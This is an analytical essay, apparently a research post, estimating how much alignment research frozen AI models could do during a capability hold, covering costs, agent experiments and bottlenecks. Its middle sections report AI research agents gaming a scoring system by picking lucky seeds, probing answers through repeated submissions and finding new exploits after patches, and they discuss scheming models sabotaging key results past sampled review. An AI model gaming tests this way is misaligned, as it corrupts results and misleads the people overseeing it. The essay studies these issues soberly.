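A developer's own costs may be well below its prices. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, a developer spends $20 billion on computing in a quarter and uses 6% of that to run 300,000 copies of an AI researcher day and night. This implies that each copy costs about $1.80 an hour to run. If an hour of human work takes 340,000 tokens, each copy does about 2.4 hours of human work in an hour, so an hour of human work costs about 75 cents. At the slower speed that Epoch AI's measurements suggest, it would cost about $2.50.

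Whether $10 or $2.50 is the better figure depends on how the chips would otherwise be used. If customers would have bought the tokens, using them for alignment costs the developer $10 in lost sales. If the chips would have sat idle, the cost is lower than $2.50, because the developer has already paid the rent.

### If prices keep falling

A budget might also go further as a hold continues. If the cost of a given level of performance kept falling smoothly by a factor of 13 a year, or about 47% a quarter, as in Epoch AI's trend, a dollar would buy 13 times as much labour on the last day of a one-year hold as on the first. Spent evenly over the year, the $1 billion would buy (13 − 1) ÷ ln 13, or about 4.7, times as much labour as at constant prices, which is about 235,000 researcher-years rather than 50,000.

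About half of that labour would come in the last three months. A six-month hold would yield only about twice as much as it would at constant prices, so a developer that counted on the full factor of 4.7 and had to stop early would get far less labour than it had planned for.

The 13-fold fall probably doesn't apply to a frozen model, because the trend depends on users continually switching models. As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains, Epoch AI looks for the cheapest model that can reach each level of performance at the time. For example, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on a test of doctoral-level science questions at a cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, replacing o3 with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna cut the cost of the same score to $0.0004 per question.

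The rules of a hold would determine how much of this it prevented. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* attributes the falling prices partly to the two methods Finnveden suggested, lower numerical precision (quantisation) and smaller models that imitate larger ones (distillation). A developer can quantise a frozen model without further training. Distillation requires training, so a hold would rule it out if it banned all training, but not if it banned only more capable models. The developer would still need to check that the small model was as safe as the original and no more capable.

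New chips account for a smaller part of the fall in costs. Dean expects the computing power you can buy for a dollar to grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. Without that growth, costs would still fall 9-fold a year, and the 4.7 would drop only to about 3.7. A developer that had rented its chips at a fixed price for the whole hold would miss the gain from new chips.

Some of the fall in prices may also reflect lower profit margins, which wouldn't help a developer running its own model. Prices for a newly reached level of performance fall by about 66% a quarter, compared with 32% two years later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports the study's possible explanation, which the study didn't test, that a developer can charge extra for a new ability until others catch up. If that explanation is right, the cost of producing tokens falls more slowly than their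 price at the frontier, where a frozen model would be.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) uses a large set of benchmark prices and finds a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year. That would multiply the labour a constant budget buys by 2.5 to 3.9. Both studies measure performance on benchmarks, and developers may train their models specifically to do well on those, so the price of research could be falling more slowly than the price of answering test questions.

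Still, a model can become much cheaper to run without being replaced. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, both existing models, and attributed them to efficiency gains. OpenAI credited some of those gains to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Sol reorganised the calculations behind each token so that chips spent less time idle. A frozen model could do the same sort of work on itself during a hold.

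| Change in costs during a one-year hold | Labour compared with constant prices | Researcher-years from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50,000 |
| One 20% cut on the first day | 1.25 | about 63,000 |
| 5-fold fall over the year | 2.5 | about 125,000 |
| 10-fold fall | 3.9 | about 195,000 |
| 13-fold fall | 4.7 | about 235,000 |
| One 80% cut on the first day | 5 | 250,000 |

An 80% cut on the first day would help slightly more than a year of Epoch AI's trend, because the developer would benefit throughout the hold. But a developer would probably have made the easiest savings before the hold began, since it already had good reasons to serve its customers cheaply. For a strict hold with no new training, a multiplier between 1 and 2.5 therefore seems more reasonable than 4.7.

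## What have AI systems achieved when set to alignment research?

Cheap labour helps only if the frozen model can do alignment research, and the estimates mostly assume that it can. In 2026, researchers began giving AI agents alignment problems and comparing the results with human work. The agents' performance has depended mostly on whether the problem came with a way to score the results.

### Nine copies on one problem

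In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for a problem that developers expect to face later, when the people training a model know less than it does and get some judgements wrong. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. On the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better.

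The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If it learns from the teacher's labels and gets 65% right, the PGR is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

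Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Each copy of Claude then got the code for those methods, an isolated workspace, and a vague starting direction, such as using tools to examine the student's internals. The copies shared their findings on a forum and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. After five days, their best method scored 0.97. The copies ran for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

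You can convert this into researcher-equivalents if you assume that every point of the score takes the same amount of labour. The copies raised the score by 0.74, 3.2 times the humans' gain in 14 researcher-days, so they did about 45 researcher-days of work. Nine copies worked for five days each, a total of 45 days, so one copy did about as much work per day as one researcher.

That assumption is probably wrong. The humans were tuning known methods, which may not be able to score much above 0.23 however long anyone tunes them. If the two humans would have needed a year (about 500 researcher-days) to invent a method that scored 0.97, each copy did the work of 11 researchers.

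Unlimited scoring, by contrast, gave the copies an advantage, because they could keep whatever happened to suit the test. Some trained with many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run) and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same experiment, says the team caught and disqualified entries like these. But Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the copies found new ones.

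The best method partly carried over to other tasks. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the second-best method made results worse. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, and gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this method as the most effective one, but according to the full report it had scored only 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that their trial was too crude, since they tested a single idea with a simple way of reading the model's preferences. They also say that the copies' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the copies started with. A developer in a capability hold needs methods that work on its own models, and the Sonnet 4 trial, the only test of this, showed no clear benefit.

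Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human played in this research. I think that understates the role of the humans, who also chose the problem, built the datasets, removed the shortcuts they could find and caught the cheating. The directions did matter, because without them the copies soon settled on similar ideas and ended at a little under three times the human score, or below 0.69. If those copies ran for as long as the ones given directions, each was worth at most 0.6 of a researcher by the same arithmetic. The directions, a short list of vague hints, therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent labour.

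### Researchers who got one try

A later experiment used a newer model, a wider range of problems and better protection against lucky results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour of training on one H200 chip.

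The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favours methods that help on all of them. Closing 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 20%, and failing to improve on just one benchmark gives zero. They disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability. An AI monitor also checked the code for methods that copied answers from a stronger model or trained on benchmark data.

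Each failure also had one benchmark that the copies never saw. The copies' top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The improvement also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, in tests by Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model to provoke bad behaviour. This is much better evidence of transfer than the nine-copy experiment provided, although the copies developed their methods on models with only about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

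The methods didn't eliminate the failures. In two runs on sycophancy, the copies closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had published on one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the copies' best method beat the best human idea, and the copies took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

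Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved on the untrained model and passed the check on general ability. A single trial run would have revealed the problem, and a researcher would normally then have revised the idea. The copies' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. Researchers at leading developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

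Leaving all that aside, the humans and the copies used similar amounts of labour. The humans spent up to eight hours on each of thirty ideas, or at most about 34 hours for each of the seven failures. If the 6.4 hours are clock time, the five copies used 32 hours in total. An hour of a copy's time would then be worth roughly an hour of a researcher's, and a copy running day and night would be worth about three researchers. But the humans worked without running experiments, while the copies could run them and see the scores. The calculation also stops when the copies pass the humans, so it leaves out what the copies found afterwards.

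Human directions no longer seemed to help. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the AI copies chose their own direction, and found that the two groups reached similar scores. They suggest that current AI systems may not need guidance from experienced people to do research.

This doesn't show that the copies could do without human research, because every run began with a survey of the published literature, and the copies followed it closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of an approach that built on a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the survey from one run, the distance closed fell from 29% to 21%. On a failure that nobody has written about, the copies would have much less to start from and no benchmark.

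A smaller test is closer to what a developer would want at the end of a hold, when a trusted model has to help align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some training with alignment-relevant data. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the score on this audit, which covered only the same ten failures.

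The copies seem to have cheated less often than the nine in the earlier experiment. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, a copy resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The researchers add that the copies weren't trying hard to avoid detection, as a scheming model presumably would.

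### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research problems that had no score to optimize. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days to answer each one, and asked members of the teams that had written the papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

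One paper, from a team that included people at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Only the persona paper is close to alignment research. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on running its model, and chips for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

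Both papers were still clear rejections. The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration of three methods, but it stopped after five, when the first method gave some encouraging results, and never explored the others. The second agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". In alignment research, a mistake like that could persuade people to abandon an approach that works.

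The agents could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. In about 15 rounds, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and its reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

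If a copy's work counts only when it produces a publishable paper, each agent was worth zero researchers for those six days. That slightly understates their work, because the graders found a few minor results interesting, such as the finding that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly. Counting only engineering gives a much higher number. Suppose a project takes one researcher 60 working days, half of them on engineering, and an agent finishes that half in six days. The agent is then worth five researchers on the engineering, even though the project still has no usable result.

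Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. The AI referee's rejections make simple prejudice a less likely explanation, although a referee that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the problems recurred.

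Opus 4.8 was also the model that beat the 28 researchers, so a weaker model can't explain the difference in results. The copies could use a score to drop a bad idea after half an hour of training and try the next one. Without a score, an agent had to judge for itself whether a result was convincing and when to start again, and it did both badly.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise, so AI systems could make systematic mistakes that neither humans nor other agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that it had aligned its next model, even if the AI systems doing the research weren't scheming. Kirgis's graders caught the mistakes because they knew the questions so well, but in a hold, most of the work would be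 on questions that no human had recently answered.

Researchers could try to find ways to score more problems. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. Anthropic hopes that better ways of learning from a weak teacher could train models to judge vaguer research tasks, such as planning a project. These would extend the kind of work that copies already do well, but they wouldn't obviously help with conceptual alignment research, which experiments can't settle. None of the three experiments included conceptual research, so they provide no direct evidence of how well a near-automation model would do it.

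### What the developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic have also measured how much their own staff rely on AI. The figures are self-reported and cover AI research in general, much of it aimed at making models more capable.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents spend very little of their output on high-level planning, and people still choose priorities and decide which results to pursue.

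OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. This would amount to 3.1 researcher-equivalents for every human on the staff only if an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It counts time spent on failed tasks and leaves out the time people spend steering the agents.

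That time could cancel out the savings. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person six hours, and succeeds at five. It has done 30 hours of human work. If each attempt needs one hour of human help, the net saving is 20 hours. If each needs three hours, the saving is zero. OpenAI doesn't say how long its interventions take. It also leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so its success rates don't cover the kind of work Kirgis's agents had the most trouble with.

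For its index, Anthropic went through internal records such as Slack messages and rated how far AI had automated each kind of research work, using a scale from Epoch AI. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area. About 30,000 agents were running at a time on the company's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

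These numbers, combined with how much faster research has become, give a rough estimate of what one agent is worth. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. If doubling the researchers makes research 1.4 times as fast, as assumed earlier, then a speedup of less than two times takes less than four times the labour. The agents would therefore be adding the equivalent of less than three researchers for each human.

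Suppose 2,000 people do research and engineering at Anthropic (an invented number). The 30,000 agents would supply fewer than 6,000 researcher-equivalents, or less than 0.2 each. Counting only the work that Claude leads gives a lower figure. If 2,000 people do the other 74%, Claude's 26% equals the work of about 700 people, or 0.02 per agent. That is probably too low, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. With 5,000 people, both figures would be two and a half times as high.

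Agents could be doing a substantial amount of work even if research speeds up only slightly, because experiments on more capable models need a lot of computing capacity and a shortage of chips may hold up the extra labour. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. Research clearly didn't speed up eightfold, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research for this reason. The graders' verdicts on the two papers also suggest this distinction.

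METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey about how useful Anthropic's models were, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and METR had previously found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's new index avoids some of these problems by using work records, but someone still has to judge who led a task.

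In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing capacity that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the capacity used for research that AI carried out. The 6% is twice the share of internal workloads that Dean gave to alignment in his forecast. If the 12% share also applies to agents, about 3,600 of the 30,000 work on safety. At 0.02 to 0.2 researcher-equivalents each, they would be equivalent to between 80 and 720 people, and the upper end exceeds McAleese's count of the whole field. But Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6 to 12% as going to safety monitoring, which may keep agents under control without producing any alignment research.

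### Compared with the estimates

The table compares these results with what two of the earlier estimates imply for a single copy.

| Source | Kind of work | Researcher-equivalents per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's inputs | Alignment research | 1.5 (assumed) |
| Dean's forecast, at 340,000 tokens per human hour | AI research | About 7 (assumed) |
| Wen and colleagues | One scored problem | About 1 |
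| Chen and colleagues | Seven scored problems | About 3 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two open-ended questions | 0 for a publishable paper |
| Anthropic's figures, with 2,000 staff | AI research of all kinds | 0.02 to 0.2 |

Finnveden's estimate of 1.5 is reasonable for problems with a score. Dean's estimate of 7 is higher than either experiment suggests, although he was describing a faster and more capable model. No evidence from open-ended research supports either estimate.

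The three experiments used Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also notes that developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so published tests may understate the abilities of the models a developer could freeze today. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with newer models. If agents using those models produce papers that the graders would accept, that would raise the estimates for a near-automation model far more than another high benchmark score would.

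Anthropic's figures are lower than those from the experiments on scored problems partly because its agents do many kinds of work, while the copies in Wen's and Chen's experiments had carefully prepared problems. Anthropic's figures are also averages over 30,000 agents. Good problems are much easier to find for nine copies than for 30,000, so a copy may be far more valuable in a small experiment than in the workforce that a hold would create.

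## How much faster does research go with many more researchers?

Suppose a capability hold gives alignment research 300 times as much labour as it has today. For a field of 600 people, that means 180,000 researcher-equivalents, including the humans. If progress rose in proportion, each year of the hold would produce as much progress as 300 years at the present pace. It would almost certainly produce much less, because good problems would run short, copies would repeat each other's work, some tasks would have to wait for a person, and adding researchers doesn't add the chips that experiments need.

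### Duplicated work

Duplicating research doesn't double its value the way building a second factory can double a company's output. As Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they do different things and somebody can combine the results.

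Economists usually represent this loss with an exponent. Allowing for researchers who work faster than today's, the formula is:

progress multiplier = s × n^λ

Here n is the number of researchers as a multiple of today's, s is how fast each of them works compared with a human, and λ is the parallelisation exponent. Extra researchers add nothing if λ is 0, and no effort is wasted if it is 1. The earlier assumption that doubling the researchers makes research about 1.4 times as fast corresponds to a λ of 0.5. Ryan Greenblatt has used 0.7 for research on language models, which he took from Tom Davidson's model of AI progress. With 300 times as many researchers, research goes 17 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and 54 times as fast if it is 0.7.

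Neither value comes from measurements of alignment research, and λ is hard to isolate even in fields with good data. Progress also depends on how far a field has already come, since ideas tend to get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a standard version of the relationship:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is research labour, A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If labour and technology have both grown steadily, technology's growth rate divided by labour's equals λ ÷ β. So you can estimate λ ÷ β from historical growth rates, but not λ itself.

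Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that Epoch AI put this ratio at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for four other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. A ratio of 1.4 could mean that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, or λ is 0.35 and β is 0.25. With 300 times as many researchers, progress would initially be 54 times as fast in the first case and 7 times as fast in the second.

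Forethought uses the ratio to mean how many times software improves twofold each time the total research done on it doubles. If alignment progress also depends on doublings of total research, a hold would have steeply diminishing returns even if no work were duplicated. A field that grew by 21% a year to reach 600 people has done about 3,000 researcher-years of work in total. One year with 180,000 researcher-equivalents would double that total almost six times, which would take the field about 21 years at its normal rate of growth. The second year would double it only once more, adding less than four years of normal progress.

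This calculation applies a pattern from software efficiency, which researchers can measure, to alignment, where they mostly lack such measurements. Alignment is also a young field and may have many easy discoveries left. Still, the pattern is a reason for a developer to expect much more progress in the first months of a hold than in the last.

### More researchers or faster ones?

Greenblatt distinguishes between hiring twice as many employees and having the same employees work twice as fast. Both double the labour, but faster employees achieve more because they don't duplicate more of each other's work, and they finish each step sooner for whoever needs it next. That is why the formula raises n to a power but not s. He estimated that the workforce improving language models was doubling each year, after adjusting for a fall in average quality, and treated this as equivalent to making the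 existing employees 1.6 times as fast.

Matching a team that works ten times as fast would take 27 times as many people with a λ of 0.7, and 100 times as many with a λ of 0.5. The same 180,000 researcher-equivalents can therefore yield very different amounts of progress.

| Parallelisation exponent | 180,000 researchers at human pace | 18,000 researchers at ten times human pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 times as fast | 39 times as fast |
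| 0.5 | 17 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 54 | 108 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 |

Finnveden's estimate looks better by this standard. With an exponent of 0.5, treating his inputs as 690,000 people working at human pace gave a multiplier of about 34. But he imagined 46,000 researchers working at 15 times human pace, which would give a multiplier of about 130.

Running copies faster means running fewer of them, though. In Dean's example, 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies, or 1,000 copies that each write 30 times as fast. The fast copies make more progress only if λ is below about 0.56, since there are 440 times as many slow copies and 440 to the power of 0.56 is about 30. If λ is 0.5, the fast copies make 1.4 times as much progress as the slow ones despite writing 93% less text. If it is 0.7, they make less than half as much. The values of λ in use fall on both sides of this threshold, so a developer couldn't be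 sure which setting to choose. It could hedge by giving long proofs to fast copies and separate experiments to slow ones.

Fast thinking doesn't speed up the experiments. Trammell notes that some of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or some other technical advance. If waiting for runs takes up half of a project's time, even a copy that thinks instantly will finish it only twice as fast.

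### How many can work at once?

Even a low exponent implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as you like. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory that brings in a huge number of engineers to raise its productivity. Productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers come, because they have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

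In his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell adds a ceiling to the standard model. He calls the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's software for running teams of agents as an example. At any moment, these tools limit how much research effort a field can absorb:

effective research effort = the smaller of the effort available and the effort that today's tools can absorb

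Suppose the tools could use the work of at most 20,000 researchers (an invented number). With an exponent of 0.5, a workforce of 180,000 would then make alignment research only about 6 times as fast, rather than 17 times. Adding a million copies wouldn't help until someone improved the tools.

Trammell mainly asks whether self-improving AI would keep accelerating. In his model, that depends partly on whether the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows. A capability hold is an easier case because the number of copies grows mostly as the model gets cheaper to run, so the tools could catch up. The developer might still be unable to use most of its copies at first, and it would be sensible to have some of them work on better coordination tools.

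Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell calls this a severe limitation. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how severe it could be. If n copies each judge an idea, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average judgement is as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

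independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about 10 independent judges, and so are a million. With a correlation of 0.5, either number is worth 2. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation for alignment research, but the nine copies in Wen's experiment soon settled on similar ideas when they had no separate directions to follow.

Trammell also expects AI teams to have advantages over human ones. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education or weeks of settling in. Copies can exchange code and complete records of their experiments. They presumably won't leave to start a competitor. They think too much alike today, but he expects developers to be able to make them more varied than a human team of the same size, because a model is much easier to change than a brain. He thinks switching from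 human to AI researchers could bring a large, one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

Much of this would apply to a frozen model. A developer could train versions with different habits of thought if the rules of the hold allowed it and no version was more capable than the original.

### Does one alignment researcher's work add to another's?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has argued that alignment researchers' efforts don't combine, because each follows a separate intuition about the problem. If he is right, λ is close to 0 for this kind of work, because one person's years of thought don't bring anyone else's idea nearer to completion. A field of 600 would then develop each idea only about as fast as one person working alone.

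Even then, adding researchers would make it more likely that one of them is right. If 100 researchers each have a different intuition, and each intuition independently has a 1% chance of leading to a solution, the chance that at least one researcher succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If copies of a single model all had the same intuition, a thousand of them would have the same 1% chance as one, although they might find out sooner whether the idea works.

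But copies that share an intuition could build on each other's work in a way that Soares thinks human researchers can't. The natural arrangement would be many teams of copies, with each team starting from a different intuition. This needs a supply of good intuitions, which might have to come from the existing field. Greenblatt, replying to the critic who doubted the value of 20,000 extra mathematicians, also argues that someone working alone on an idea nobody else understands still benefits from working ten times as fast.

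Soares's claim is also much less convincing for empirical research than for conceptual research. A method that makes a model less sycophantic works for people who don't share its inventor's intuitions, and Chen's copies started from published work by people they had never worked with.

### Tasks that stay at human pace

How much AI can accelerate a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks, according to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Amdahl's law covers the simplest case. If AI does a fraction p of the work instantly and the rest stays at human pace, then:

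largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

In *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, McAleese, who counted the field's researchers, applies this to alignment. He imagines 100 tasks that take an hour each. If AI does 90 of them instantly, the other ten still take ten hours, so the work goes 10 times as fast. Automating half the tasks would double the speed, and automating 99% would make the work 100 times as fast.

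Higher speeds leave very little time for tasks that AI can't do. For a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year to go 300 times as fast, those tasks would have to take up less than seven hours of today's working year. For the 52,000-fold speed-up in the literal reading of 1,000 years in a week, they could take up only a little over two minutes, or about 0.002% of the year's work.

Amdahl's law assumes that every task is needed in a fixed proportion. In practice, researchers can often do more of one thing to make up for having less of another. For instance, a team that is short of good judgement about which experiment to run could simply run all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general ceiling that allows for this:

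largest possible research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Research capacity also can't exceed the total labour of humans and AI, which here is 300 times today's.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest speed-up if tasks can't replace each other (σ = 0) | Largest speed-up if they partly can (σ = 0.5) |
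|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 300, the limit set by total labour |

A near-automation model that could do 90% of tasks might therefore speed up research by at most 10 or at most 100 times. The formulas are just arithmetic, but the values of α and σ for alignment research are guesses. Running every possible experiment is a decent substitute for judgement when each experiment produces a score, but a poor one when somebody has to read a long argument and decide whether it is sound.

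The limit may not show up at first. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a system until the parts it can't improve limit the whole system. In their example, two necessary processes use computing capacity. However much AI reduces what the first uses, the total can't fall below what the second uses. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify. Alignment research has a similar division between scored problems and conceptual ones, so research could go very fast at the start of a hold, and the remaining work could then go at nearly the old pace.

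### Checking the results

Human review is probably the hardest of the slow tasks to give up, since the point of it is to find out whether the AI's work can be trusted. The largest AI workforce that people can keep up with is:

number of reviewers × hours of AI work that one hour of review covers

At McAleese's rate of one hour of review for a 100-hour paper, 600 people doing nothing but review could check the work of 60,000 researcher-equivalents, a third of the 180,000. If each paper took an eight-hour day, they could check the work of only 7,500 researcher-equivalents. Even a day may be too little, because the graders who found the faults in Kirgis's AI-written papers had already spent months on the same questions.

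People might not need to read all of an AI workforce's output. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. If an AI workforce spent nine tenths of its hours on failures that it recognised and discarded, people would only need to check the work from the remaining tenth. At a day per paper, the 600 reviewers could then keep up with 75,000 researcher-equivalents.

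In a contest about speed, it is easy to tell whether an idea worked by checking the time. Kirgis's agents had no such check, and one of them dismissed a whole class of methods after testing a few. Two people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI would easily produce many ideas, but that telling the good ones from the bad would be harder. If they are right, adding copies of the AI makes the shortage of reviewers worse.

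A developer could remove most of the delay by having AI do most of the reviewing and asking people to check a sample. But copies of the frozen model may share the author's blind spots, in which case a large panel of them could be worth only a few independent reviewers. Checking a sample is also better at catching ordinary mistakes than sabotage, since a scheming model could limit its sabotage to the few results that matter most. The 180,000 are useful only to the extent that people will rely on work they haven't read.

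### Waiting for experiments

Constraints on automated AI research came up in 16 of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing capacity came up in 11, more than twice as many as data did. Some researchers saw it as an engineering problem that more hardware would solve, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this limit with a formula that economists use for labour and capital:

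Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of research, L is labour and K is computing capacity, all as multiples of today's. The weight α, which is different from the α in the previous formula, is roughly the share of the work that depends on computing capacity. Forethought sets it at one half. The parameter ρ measures how well labour and computing capacity can replace each other. If ρ is below 0 and K stays at 1, adding labour can never speed research up to more than α^(1/ρ) times today's speed. With a ρ of −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32.

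| ρ | Limit with unlimited labour | Speed with 300 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 4.4 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 8 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 0 | None | 17 |

Studies of other parts of the economy usually put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. One study of US manufacturing implies about −0.4, which would limit AI research to about 6 times its present speed. Forethought argues that such estimates are a weak guide to AI research and that the most likely range is between −0.2 and 0. It gives several reasons:

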